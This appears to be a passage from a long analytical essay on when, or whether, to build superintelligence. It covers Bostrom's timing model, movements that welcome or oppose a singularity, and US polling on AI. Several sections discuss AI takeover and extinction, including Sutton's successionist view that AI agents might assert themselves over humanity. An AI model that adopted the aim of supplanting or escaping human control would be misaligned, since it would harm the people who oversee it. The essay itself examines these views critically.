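One medical study offers indirect evidence. Researchers asked hospital patients aged 80 or over how much of a remaining year they would give up to spend the rest in excellent health, and more than two thirds would give up a month at most. Bostrom rightly cites this as evidence that old people still want to live. It also implies that most of these patients valued a year in their present condition at least eleven-twelfths as much as a healthy one. They did not think they had little to lose, so it is harder to assume that illness alone would make people reckless.

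### People who do not exist yet

Bostrom's calculation leaves out everyone who might be born later. If a launch fails, the people alive today lose an average of 40 years of life each, and all later generations are never born.

In comments on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Oliver Habryka argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have risked everything for a slim chance of immortality, and that humanity would probably have died out long ago if they had. Bostrom had said in an earlier reply that he was not defending the person-affecting view as correct. He thinks it may be part of a more plausible view, and that it is worth knowing what each part of that view implies. He replied to Habryka that governments are closer to serving their present citizens than to serving all possible future people equally. Habryka answered that people can care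 less about the unborn than about the living without being indifferent to extinction.

Commenters disagree about how much ordinary people care about future generations. Habryka thought they cared quite strongly about the future of humanity. Another commenter disagreed, citing research by Schubert and colleagues in which participants did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked in the plainest way.

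Even a little concern for future generations greatly delays the launch. One commenter recalculated Bostrom's waiting times for people who would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for those generations. With a 20 percent risk of extinction that falls by a tenth each year, the launch moved from 8 months away to 11 years away. Waiting would reduce these people's life expectancy from about 1,120 years to about 1,008, but the risk at launch would be about 6 percent, compared with 19 percent at the purely selfish launch date.

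However, counting future people can also raise the acceptable risk. In Jones's model with infinite consumption and *γ* at 2, giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk from 7 percent to 3 percent if AI leaves mortality unchanged. But if AI halves mortality, the acceptable risk rises from 30 percent to 91 percent, because every later generation also lives longer and the population becomes much larger. Someone who doubts that a larger population is better in itself has little reason to accept that result.

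### More than a long life

Jan Kulveit objected that a count of healthy years leaves out other things most people want: for their children to be happy, for the world to continue, and perhaps to live in a world they understand. Bostrom had already considered children. An old woman may favour delay for her grandson's sake, but he may favour haste for hers, and Bostrom guesses that these wishes roughly cancel out. He replied to the last point that most people do not understand the world now, and that AI could explain it better.

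The cancelling argument works only for relatives who are alive. A couple who hope to have children in ten years care about people who cannot care about them in return, and if a launch failed, those children would never exist.

Another objection is that death may not be the worst outcome. One commenter feared that a few powerful people would control a superintelligence and keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Another replied that the powerful would have no economic use for servants once machines did everything better, though cruelty would remain possible. If the probability of a fate as bad as 1,400 good years are good is *y*, the gamble is worth taking only if *x* + 2*y* is below 97 percent. With a one-in-four chance of such a fate, a person should accept no more than a 47 percent chance of death.

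### An operation nobody can refuse

A heart patient can decline surgery, but if somebody launches a superintelligence, people who would have declined face the same risk as everyone else. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström complains that Bostrom says nothing about consent. Häggström accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but he thinks a solid majority should agree before anyone launches one.

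Bostrom had answered a similar complaint from Kulveit. He argued that analysing a patient's options does not take the decision away from her, and that one can study the consequences of a launch without settling who should decide on it. He also expects the outcome to depend on processes that are not especially legitimate, so he thinks it useful to know which way to nudge them. This is a fair defence of calculating the risks, but it does not answer someone who has seen the calculations and still refuses.

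The paper's most quoted number, 97 percent, is also its most disputed. A critic noted that Bostrom allows the risk to mean the expected share of humanity that dies. By the same arithmetic, people should agree to kill 97 percent of the population for certain so that the remaining 3 percent could live for 1,400 years. Hardly anyone would accept that, but a 97 percent chance of killing everybody seems worse, because it would probably leave no one to continue humanity. Jones admits that his own model has the same weakness, since it treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population.

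Bostrom replied that he never meant to show that a 97 percent risk is acceptable. The simple model shows only that a launch would raise life expectancy under certain assumptions, and it ignores fairness and people's dislike of gambling with their lives. He added that killing people by lottery may be wrong in a way that allowing technology to progress is not, even if the expected deaths are equal. The paper disclaims "any particular policy prescriptions".

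Häggström regards such disclaimers as a way to avoid responsibility for a reckless message. The abstract and conclusion do name the person-affecting view, but they state the surgery comparison without conditions. The calculation is also useful to someone who rejects that view, because it shows that to want haste she would have to believe that success would bring her a very long life, that waiting would not reduce the risk much, and that nobody else's future counts for much.

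### What risk people say they would accept

No published survey seems to have tested these models by asking people what chance of extinction they would accept in return for a much longer life. Häggström guesses that if someone offered the average person a life of 1,000 years at some risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030, she would not name 95 percent, 20 percent or even 1 percent as acceptable, but would find the question absurd. He may be right, but he has no data. Scott Aaronson might accept a 2 percent risk, his "Faust parameter", for answers to the greatest questions, but this is one person's figure and concerns knowledge rather than lifespan.

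Existing surveys include related questions. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) had people estimate, from 0 to 100 percent, how likely AI is to cause human extinction in the next decade or two, and separately choose between speeding up AI, keeping the present pace, slowing down and pausing indefinitely. Someone who put the risk at 10 percent and still wanted to speed up would presumably accept at least that much. But someone who wanted to slow down might have almost any limit on the risk they would accept. By Bostrom's formula, even a purely selfish person who would accept a 90 percent risk if she had no alternative should often prefer to wait for a smaller one.

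*Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports how 1,100 people rated statements about AI in ten years' time, on scales where negative numbers mean low or bad. The statement that humans can no longer control AI scored 57 for risk, −24 for benefit and −46 for overall value. Participants thought it slightly more likely than not. They disliked the idea, but the statement did not include a cure or longer life that might have made the risk worth taking.

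A proper test would have to specify both the risk and the reward, and vary them. Researchers could offer 20 extra years to some people and 1,000 to others, and see whether the second group accepted more risk, as both models predict. They would also need to say who else might die, because a woman of 80 who would accept a one-in-ten risk to her own life may not accept the same risk to her grandson's.

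## Movements that welcome a singularity and movements that oppose it

Since the 1990s, small groups have organised to bring about a singularity, and others have organised to prevent or delay it. Unlike most people, they have written down their reasons, so readers can see which beliefs lead someone to welcome or oppose a singularity. Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings are especially useful because he has argued for both sides.

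### The duty to hurry

In November 1996 Yudkowsky, then 17, announced his new web page, *Staring Into The Singularity*, in a mailing-list post titled *Sites* (Yudkowsky, 1996). He said the page would explain why it was futile to discuss life after a singularity, which he thought people could not comprehend. It would also give an "Interim Meaning Of Life", which was to reach the singularity as fast as possible.

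He soon had an argument for this, which he reconstructed years later in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences. Nobody knows whether life has a meaning. Let *p* be the probability that it does, and let *D* be how much better building a superintelligence would then be than not building one. If life has no meaning, all outcomes are worth the same, so the difference is zero. The expected advantage of building is therefore

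*p* × *D* + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *pD*

Yudkowsky argued that people can disregard the possibility that life is meaningless and act as if it has a meaning. Since they had failed to discover that meaning, he concluded that they needed a superintelligence to find it. By this reasoning, if the superintelligence then wiped out humanity, either that was the right thing to do or no action was right.

The cancelling works, but the argument doesn't show that *D* is positive. Yudkowsky had assumed that any mind that worked out what was right would feel bound to do it. A machine might understand human morality perfectly and have no motive to follow it.

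By September 1998, Yudkowsky was less sure that people would survive. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (Yudkowsky, 1998), he still expected superintelligences to be ethical, but thought they might take people apart for their atoms anyway. He asked whether it would be so horrible if humanity died "giving birth to something greater". He wrote that his dedication would hardly change if the probabilities of these outcomes varied between 0 and 90 percent. He considered this a strength because it let him weigh the arguments calmly, but it also meant that evidence about the risk would have little effect on his plans.

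*The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000) defines a singularitarian as someone who thinks greater-than-human intelligence should be created and works to create it. Yudkowsky expected that somebody would eventually build either a superintelligence or a superweapon, probably using nanotechnology, the engineering of matter atom by atom. He thought people could choose only which came first, and he preferred the superintelligence because it, unlike a weapon, might have a conscience. He also argued that delay would leave living people to die of old age, perhaps including his four living grandparents.

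Duty mattered to him more than curiosity, though he accepted curiosity about the Singularity as a reason to help. He felt that he could look any starving or abused person in the eye because he was working to end all such suffering. He also required singularitarians to share whatever fate they expected for everyone else. This excluded anyone who hoped to become the first superhuman mind and leave the rest behind, but not someone who expected a singularity to exterminate humanity, if she expected to die too. The rule did not forbid imposing a shared risk on people who had not agreed to it.

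Yudkowsky opposed bans even on nanotechnology, though he thought the technology would lead to a short, planet-wide war. He argued that a ban would leave the work to rogue states and terrorists, and that fear of one technology would spread to the others. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) had already proposed an institution to bring about the singularity. In July 2000 he and others founded the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI.

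### Merging with the machines

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, brought the idea of a singularity to a much larger audience with his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, which predicts one around 2045. *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* (Geraci and Robinson, 2019) traces his ideas largely to the roboticist Hans Moravec. Both men expected computer hardware to improve exponentially until machines equalled people and then quickly surpassed them. They thought people could keep up only by merging with machines, for example by uploading their minds into computers. The resulting society would spread through space, and Kurzweil describes the universe as "waking up".

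The main attraction of merging with machines is escape from death, which Kurzweil promises his readers. He has long followed a strict health regime in the hope of living until the technology arrives. Merging would also avoid a conflict between people and superintelligent machines, since people would become those machines instead of being replaced by them. But people would get these benefits only if an uploaded mind is the same person, because the original would still die if the upload were a copy.

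Kurzweil also used the word "singularitarian" more loosely, for anyone who understands the singularity and has thought about what it implies for their own life. A person could qualify without doing anything. Because he expected exponential growth to continue, he had less reason than Yudkowsky to call for activists. Some people still use the label. Transpolitica's *The Singularitarian Stance*, for example, was written by someone who has it on his business card.

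### Effective accelerationism

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began online in 2022 and treats rapid technological progress as almost a law of nature. One of its founding texts, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, appeared that July on the blog of "Beff Jezos", whom Forbes later identified as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked at Google. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* lists the investor Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan, the president of the start-up funder Y Combinator, among the people the movement attracted.

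The *Notes* start from thermodynamics. A result in physics known as Crooks's theorem compares the chance that a process runs forwards with the chance that it runs backwards:

*P*(forwards)/*P*(backwards) = e^(*S*/*k*)

Here *S* is the entropy the process produces and *k* is a physical constant. A process that produces a lot of entropy almost never reverses, so smashed eggs do not reassemble. The *Notes* go much further and claim that the universe exponentially favours futures in which matter captures more energy and uses it up. On this view, life, intelligence and capitalism are successively better ways to do this, and e/acc aims to speed up the process until it reaches a "technocapital singularity". Crooks's theorem does not imply any of that, because it compares a process with its own reversal and does not compare kinds of civilisation.

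The case against regulation rests on Fisher's theorem, a result in evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, average fitness rises at a rate equal to the variance in fitness. Suppose half of an economy grows by 2 percent a year and the other half by 6 percent. The average is 4 percent and the variance is 0.02², or 0.0004. Average growth therefore rises by about 0.04 percentage points in the first year, because the faster half becomes a larger share of the economy. If a regulator made every firm grow at 4 percent, average growth would stop rising. The *Notes* conclude that governments should let people experiment freely. But fitness here means only the ability to grow, so a company that harms people, such as a cigarette maker, can still have high fitness.

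The aim of following the "will of the universe" also confuses what spreads with what is good. A reader responded with a story about a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer on the grounds that nature intends her body to fertilise the soil. Even if physics favoured a future without people, people with this aim would need a separate reason to help bring it about.

The e/acc position therefore depends mainly on belief in inevitability and very little on the hope of escaping death. The *Notes* deny any particular allegiance to biological life and propose moving intelligence into other materials so that it can spread to the stars. They dismiss the fear that unconscious machines will take over, arguing that conscious machines would outcompete them, but support this only with a guess that consciousness appears once intelligence passes a certain scale.

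A 2026 LessWrong post, *The Slow Death of the Accelerationist*, describes effective accelerationism (e/acc) as mostly dead. It argues that believing in AI no longer made anyone special once AI became ordinary, and that people began to worry about their jobs. One commenter thought e/acc had faded because its supporters got the lightly regulated industry they wanted. If so, its decline is poor evidence that its aims have lost influence.

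### Accepting a successor

Successionists think that AI could rightly replace humanity as the leading form of intelligence. The best known is Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for his work on machines that learn by trial and error. Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) reports his argument that people around the world do not agree on a common plan, and that researchers will eventually create true intelligence, which will then surpass that of present-day humans. He concludes that AI will end up with power, since power tends to flow to the most intelligent agents.

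Each step is open to question. People have sometimes agreed to limit a technology without agreeing on much else. The most intelligent people rarely run countries, though a superintelligence might have a far larger advantage over people than an intelligent person has over others. More importantly, the argument shows at most that succession will happen, not that anyone should be glad. Sutton's case for being glad relies on a view of the universe in which AI is the next great step. In *The future of AI*, he wants people to meet it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". According to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge*, he expects the creation of superintelligent agents to take several decades and to be an "unalloyed good".

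A sense of adventure is close to curiosity, and pride suggests a parent watching a child do well. Sutton also made a practical argument against keeping AI agents in an inferior position, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* He warned that they might eventually assert themselves as humanity's successors anyway. Someone who accepted all this could still want to slow AI development, if only to prepare those successors better.

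Daniel Faggella, who hosts a series of interviews on the subject, is more selective. He asks his guests what would make a "worthy successor", which he describes in *Scott Aaronson* as a posthuman intelligence that deserves to steer the future. On this view, a singularity could go wrong even if the machines flourished, because the machines that took over might be unworthy.

In *My podcast with Dan Faggella*, Aaronson, one of the guests, recounts his main disagreement with Faggella. Faggella thought a future AI's values would probably be as incomprehensible to people as human values are to a sea snail, and that people should accept this. Aaronson answered that some moral rules, such as treating others as one would like to be treated, might hold for every thriving civilisation, much as 5 is a prime number everywhere. Aaronson said that if he was wrong and the values of future minds were completely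 alien, he could have no preferences about their future. This is a serious problem for Faggella, because someone who cannot understand a successor's values also cannot tell whether it is worthy.

### What changed Yudkowsky's mind

Around 2000, Yudkowsky began to study how to give an AI a morality, a project he called Friendly AI. At first he treated it as a backup in case life turned out to have no meaning that a machine could discover. His institute still planned to start programming as soon as it had the money.

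In late 2002, Yudkowsky looked back at his 1997 designs and concluded that, so far as they made sense at all, they would have killed everyone. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, on Read the Sequences, he describes realising that "Nature was allowed to kill me". He had long known that nanotechnology could wipe out humanity, but he had believed that if people survived long enough to build a superintelligence, it would be too clever to go wrong. In an email, *Re* (Yudkowsky, 2004), he called this his mistake about the "inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences.

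Yudkowsky still wants a superintelligence. He and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. On the book's website, they write in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?* that it would be a great tragedy if humanity never created smarter-than-human minds. Yudkowsky adds that he spent several years as an "accelerationist". He has changed his mind about what a superintelligence would do if people built it soon, but not about how good a friendly one would be.

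Yudkowsky also changed his rule for acting on incomplete knowledge. When he was younger, he thought he should act on his best guess because so many people were dying. He now thinks nobody should take a step that might be catastrophic, however good the reasons for hurrying. Without this change, he might have joined the developers who admit the danger but race to build a safer system than their rivals. He suspects that these developers find it easier to imagine a competitor beating them than their own mistake killing everyone.

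Others still hold the belief he abandoned. *A Critique of MIRI's "The Problem"*, a LessWrong post published shortly before the book, argues that a machine that keeps improving itself must become wise as well as intelligent.

Yudkowsky and Soares also answer those who want to build superintelligence quickly to save people from ageing. They are nearly certain that a superintelligence built soon would kill those people, whereas Bostrom weighs the risk of a launch against the deaths that delay would allow. Yudkowsky and Soares recommend ordinary medical research, narrow AI tools and preserving the brains of the dead until doctors can revive them. If brain preservation works, it weakens the case for haste, because people who die waiting could still have a long life. But nobody has revived a preserved brain, so its chance of success may be very low.

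### Would a superintelligence be curious?

Some people who want to hurry the singularity expect a superintelligence to share human feelings. They argue that it would have to be curious, because a mind that never explored would not learn enough to become superintelligent. They think a curious mind would value novelty and variety, so it would want an interesting universe with people in it.

In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a superintelligence would investigate things, but not that it would enjoy doing so. It could calculate how much each piece of information was likely to help it, as in the standard economic theory of gambling decisions. People sometimes discover something valuable by looking into an oddity for no clear reason, as when they dig up a strange patch of soil and find treasure. A machine could learn that such searches are occasionally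 useful and set aside time for them without feeling wonder.

An AI without curiosity would also have no reason to make itself curious. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that wants only to fill the universe with tiny titanium cubes. It could correctly predict that it would be glad afterwards if it gave itself a love of discovery. But it would then spend some resources on discovery and make fewer cubes, so the change would be a mistake by its present standards. A person would likewise refuse a pill that made her love titanium cubes above everything else, even though she would be happy with the result.

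They make a similar point about boredom. An AI that wanted to eat the tastiest possible cheesecake might use up a galaxy testing recipes. Once further tests stopped being worthwhile, it would turn the remaining galaxies into the best cheesecake it had found and eat that forever. It would know that a human would find this dull, but it would not care.

These examples show only that a very capable mind could lack human curiosity. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that language models, which learn from human writing, might come to value some useful strategies for their own sake, as people do. But even real curiosity would not make a superintelligence safe, because it could lead the system to harm people, just as human curiosity about mice has led to many mice dying in laboratories.

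### From relinquishment to prohibition

The best-known early call for restraint was *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an essay that Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, published in Wired magazine in April 2000. Joy feared robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology more than nuclear weapons, because their products could copy themselves and a small group could make them without rare materials. He proposed "relinquishment", which meant giving up the most dangerous technologies and limiting the search for certain kinds of knowledge.

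Joy was therefore asking people to restrain their curiosity. Most later campaigners have asked only that companies not build certain machines. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American non-profit, published an open letter asking laboratories for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Yudkowsky thought the letter asked for too little, so he did not sign it and called for an indefinite worldwide halt. PauseAI, a group founded in the Netherlands that year, holds street protests and campaigns for an international treaty.

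FLI's next major appeal, the Statement on Superintelligence, calls for an open-ended prohibition on developing superintelligence, to last until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that developers will do it "safely and controllably". FLI's own pages give dates from September 2025 to March 2026 for the campaign, but AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported the launch on 22 October 2025, with more than 700 signatories. FLI counted over 15,000 signatures by that evening, CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* later reported over 50,000, and FLI listed 134,015 by June 2026.

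Anyone can sign, so the total is weak evidence of what most people think, but the range of signatories is striking. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) names Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. They do not all want the same future. The AI scientist Yoshua Bengio describes what people must do to "safely advance toward superintelligence", while the actor Stephen Fry calls it "a frontier too far" and the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore calls creating it immoral. They can all sign because the statement leaves open whether anyone should ever lift the prohibition.

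The campaigners argue that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, that the public has not agreed to the risk, and that people can have most of the benefits without building one. Moore, for instance, wants powerful AI tools that help cure diseases. Keep the Future Human calls this "Tool AI" and defines it as AI that enhances human abilities and stays under guaranteed control. Curing ageing would remove the best self-interested reason for haste, but a tool that could do it might have to plan and carry out years of research on its own, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee control of such a system.

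Yudkowsky once warned that a ban would drive the work into secret laboratories. The warning still applies to these proposals, and he has never thought it foolish, but he now thinks having no ban would be worse.

### The likeness to religion

In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, argues that Moravec and Kurzweil took the structure of their hopes from Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. According to Geraci and Robinson, both traditions divide the world in two, which in the AI version means mind and body or machine and biology. In both, people are unhappy with the present world, where minds learn slowly and bodies die, and look forward to a glorious new one where transformed people will live forever. Geraci also likens the thousand-year reign of Jesus to the idea that technology will create a paradise on Earth before machines replace biological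 life.

The description fits Kurzweil well but others less well. Sutton does not promise believers eternal life, and in 1998 Yudkowsky was prepared for everyone to die. In 2000 he insisted that a singularity would be a natural event that people would cause by pressing buttons, not by chanting spells. He told anyone who wanted to bring about Armageddon to call himself an Armageddonist.

Critics have also compared fear of AI to religion. In a comment on Aaronson's blog, Hyman Rosen called this fear "religious terror" and compared it to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. He wanted experiments showing that minds thousands of times greater than ours are possible. Aaronson had already answered an earlier version of this complaint by saying that few top scientists hold traditional religious beliefs, whereas many worry about AI.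 He had also noticed that the experts who were more worried had tended to predict AI's progress more accurately.

A belief can resemble a religious one and still be true. The blog Amor Mundi (2007) carries a rejoinder to the religious comparison that makes this point. According to the rejoinder, critics must examine the substance of the claims, and the evidence for them is far better than for religious ones. A prediction in 1940 that a single bomb would soon destroy a city would also have sounded like prophecy.

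The likeness does give people a reason to check their motives. If fear of death is the main reason someone believes a singularity will save her, her belief is not evidence that it will. She should look again at the evidence, which might still support her. The same applies to people who expect a catastrophe. Beth Singler, who also contributed to the symposium that Geraci and Robinson introduced, traces both hope and despair about AI to anxiety.

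### Cosmists and Terrans

Hugo de Garis, an Australian-born AI researcher, thought the disagreement would end in war. In *The Artilect War* (2005), he predicts that the dominant question of this century will be whether to build "artilects", godlike machines vastly more intelligent than people. Cosmists would see building them as a kind of religious duty and the next step in evolution. Terrans would want to forbid artilects because they might exterminate humanity, and would eventually attack the Cosmists to prevent their construction. De Garis expected the war, fought with twenty-first-century weapons, to kill billions of people. He sympathised with the Cosmists, though the prospect frightened him.

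Sutton and the e/acc *Notes* are recognisably Cosmist, and Moore sounds like a Terran. Kurzweil belongs with the group de Garis called Cyborgists, who want to become artilects themselves. Yudkowsky fits none of these groups, because he wants a superintelligence eventually but would forbid everyone from building one now.

De Garis's two sides agree that the machines might destroy humanity but disagree about whether building them would be worth that loss. In the actual dispute, many people disagree about how likely the danger is. Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* finds that accelerationists have much in common with effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible and often work on AI safety. Their most important difference is over how likely AI is to cause an existential catastrophe, which accelerationists consider very unlikely or impossible.

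Evidence can sometimes settle a disagreement about danger, but de Garis's Cosmists and Terrans would have kept disagreeing even if they had known all the facts. Convincing evidence that developers could control a superintelligence should win over Bengio and perhaps Yudkowsky, but not Moore. Evidence that they could not should worry most accelerationists, though someone who would accept human extinction in return for a greater successor might still want to go ahead.

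So far the two sides have fought with open letters, lobbying and lawsuits, and some people have changed sides. De Garis may also have overestimated how many people would care enough to fight.

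## What the public says when asked

Few people belong to any of these movements, and most have never had to decide whether they want a superintelligence. Pollsters have asked about it mostly in the United States, where most people would like AI companies to slow down. Nearly a third of Americans say nobody should ever build a machine that far surpasses people at almost everything, while about one in twenty want one as quickly as possible.

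### Expert-level and superhuman AI

The most direct evidence comes from Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). The polling firm surveyed 2,000 American adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025 and weighted the sample to match the population. The non-profit that organised the Statement on Superintelligence published the results on its website three days before the statement's launch.

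Respondents read descriptions of two kinds of AI. Expert-level AI pursues complex goals on its own and matches skilled human experts at a wide range of tasks, such as running a research project or managing a company. Superhuman AI, which is effectively superintelligence, significantly exceeds the best people at virtually all intellectual tasks. Respondents also read that, according to many AI researchers, superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks because the systems could speed up their own improvement, a scenario close to an intelligence explosion.

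The table shows what they wanted, in percent.

| | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Never develop it | 17 | 30 |
| Develop it only once it is shown to be safe and controllable | 40 | 34 |
| Ambiguous | 22 | 16 |
| Develop it through normal business or as quickly as possible | 17 | 16 |

Most people in the bottom row would leave the matter to normal business. Only 5 percent wanted expert-level or superhuman AI as quickly as possible, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025).

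The share of Americans who would never allow the technology is nearly twice as high for superhuman AI as for expert-level AI, while the share who would let companies proceed is almost the same for both. About one American in six seems untroubled by the difference between AI that equals experts and AI that far exceeds them.

People who say superintelligence should never be built and people who say it should not be built until it is safe both oppose building it now, as do the signatories of the Statement on Superintelligence.

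Respondents also rated reasons for and against building superhuman AI. The table shows the percentage who called each one a good reason.

| Reason to build it | % | Reason not to build it | % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving all major scientific challenges | 67 | Possible human extinction | 66 |
| Creating abundance and ending scarcity | 66 | AI becoming impossible to control | 66 |
| Competing with other countries | 59 | AI replacing human decision-making | 65 |
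| Ending disease, ageing and death | 58 | Power for whoever creates it | 65 |
| Exploring and colonising space | 56 | AI improving beyond human intervention | 64 |
| Expanding human abilities and consciousness | 53 | Transforming human society and values | 61 |

Ending disease, ageing and death ranked only fourth as a reason to build superhuman AI, and 22 percent called it a bad reason. Yet in the models of Jones and Bostrom, a much longer life is the main benefit that could justify a self-interested person in accepting a large risk. Curing diseases was a far more popular reason to build expert-level AI, with 83 percent calling it good and 8 percent bad. Many people may want cures for particular illnesses but have doubts about abolishing death. They may also think that less powerful AI could find the cures.

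The reasons against building superhuman AI got such similar ratings that their order means little. Human extinction was called a bad reason not to build it by 23 percent of respondents. Most of them probably thought extinction was too unlikely to matter, or misread the question because it had a "not" in the middle.

Many people expect superhuman AI but would rather not have it. Two thirds of respondents thought somebody would develop it, while 23 percent thought governments or technical obstacles would prevent it. The Future of Life Institute reports that 49 percent expected it within five years.

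### Slowing down or stopping

The polls of autumn 2026 mostly concern AI in general, so they measure attitudes to a singularity less directly. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September, Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Most were worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll released on 30 September, offered respondents four policies for American AI companies. Thirty percent of adults wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, and 47 percent wanted them to slow down. Together these groups make up more than three quarters of adults, but those who would stop development are a minority here too.

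The poll also asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Thirty-eight percent were very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned, a total of 73 percent. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, concludes that most Americans believe there is a risk to human survival. That is a fair conclusion if "a risk" can mean a small one. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1 percent has good reason to be very concerned, so the answers do not show how likely respondents thought extinction was.

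Much of the public's fear of AI is about how other people will use it. When Quinnipiac University asked respondents which worried them more, 52 percent chose humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent chose AI agents doing so on their own. People in the larger group might accept a superintelligence they trusted to keep dictators and terrorists in check. But they would also have to trust whoever built it, and 74 percent of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

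The Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 percent thought AI was developing too quickly and 8 percent too slowly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) adds that 27 percent thought the pace was about right. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, compared with about half for promoting innovation and slightly fewer for competing with China.

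Earlier polls suggest that these three results were not just a reaction to the burst of news about rogue AI agents that preceded them. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives almost the same figure for February, 63 percent. In Quinnipiac University's polls, the share who said AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives was slightly lower in September, at 53 percent, than in March.

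Respondents did not have to give anything up when they answered these questions. Quinnipiac University came closest to testing what people would sacrifice when it asked about making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". Eighty-six percent were in favour and 9 percent against. But slower development is an abstract loss, and people might answer differently if asked about a cancer drug arriving five years later.

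### Hope and fear in the same people

People often give both optimistic and pessimistic answers in the same poll, though the results can seem to show two separate camps. If 70 percent of a sample agree with an optimistic statement and 60 percent with a pessimistic one, at least 30 percent must agree with both, because the two groups add up to 130 percent.

In several surveys, so many people gave each of two answers that some must have given both. In Bryson Gillette's survey, 67 percent thought that solving the great scientific problems was a good reason to build superhuman AI, and 64 percent wanted nobody to build it, at least until it is safe, so at least 31 percent held both views. CBS News (2026) asked in May what AI companies were trying to achieve. Seventy-one percent thought they were trying to make scientific and medical advances, and 78 percent thought they were trying to give themselves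 more power, so at least 49 percent believed both.

A University of Wisconsin team found similarly mixed views when it surveyed 2,519 adults online in October 2025. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports that 65.9 percent agreed that using AI in science and technology would let humanity "push beyond its current limits", while 59.4 percent agreed that it would cross boundaries that should not be crossed. At least a quarter of the sample must have agreed with both statements. Some of them may see going beyond human limits as crossing such a boundary.

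The Wisconsin researchers also asked whether it is wrong to create AI regardless of its benefits, and 26.5 percent agreed while 49.5 percent disagreed. People split almost evenly on whether it would be irresponsible *not* to create AI, given the benefits, with 35.6 percent agreeing and 33.8 percent disagreeing. Only a minority seem to think creating AI is wrong in itself, and a somewhat larger minority seem to feel the duty to build it that the young Yudkowsky felt.

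The examples of AI in that survey included self-driving cars and film recommendations, yet 26.5 percent of respondents thought it wrong to create such things. In the same month, only 17 percent of Bryson Gillette's respondents chose "never" for expert-level AI, which is much more powerful. This difference is strange, but agreeing with a moral statement may be easier than picking a permanent ban from a list of policies.

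People also worry more about AI's effect on society than on themselves. In the Wisconsin survey, 48.6 percent rated AI's risk to society in the top two of five categories, but only 24.1 percent rated the risk to themselves that high. About a quarter rated its benefit in the top two categories, both for society and for themselves. A Fox News poll of voters, which Balara (2026) describes, has the same pattern. Fifty-six percent thought that AI hurts job creation and 21 percent that it helps, but on their own lives they were nearly even, at 30 percent to 26. These figures suggest that resistance to AI is not purely a personal calculation, since someone who considered only her own gains and losses would have little reason to object.

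Many people would accept AI's benefits if a person stayed in charge. A March 2026 poll (Quinnipiac University, 2026) asked people to suppose that an AI tool had proved more accurate than humans at reading medical scans. 81 percent still wanted both the AI and a human to read their scans, while 14 percent wanted only the human and 3 percent wanted only the AI. A doctor can check an AI's reading of a scan, but a human reviewer might be unable to follow a superintelligence's reasoning. People would then have to choose between the better answer and one that a person could check.

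### How opinion has moved

Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,000 American adults in June 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT. They asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which they defined as machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human does today. This is closer to expert-level AI than to superintelligence. Thirty-one percent supported developing high-level machine intelligence, 27 percent opposed it, 29 percent were neutral and 12 percent did not know.

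The same respondents were more pessimistic about the outcome than about developing the machines. Thirty-four percent expected such machines to harm humanity, including 12 percent who chose "extremely bad", an option that mentioned human extinction. Only 26 percent expected them to be good. Since 31 percent supported development, at least 5 percent supported it without expecting a good outcome. The survey did not ask why, but they may have been undecided about the outcome, thought another country would build the machines anyway, or been curious.

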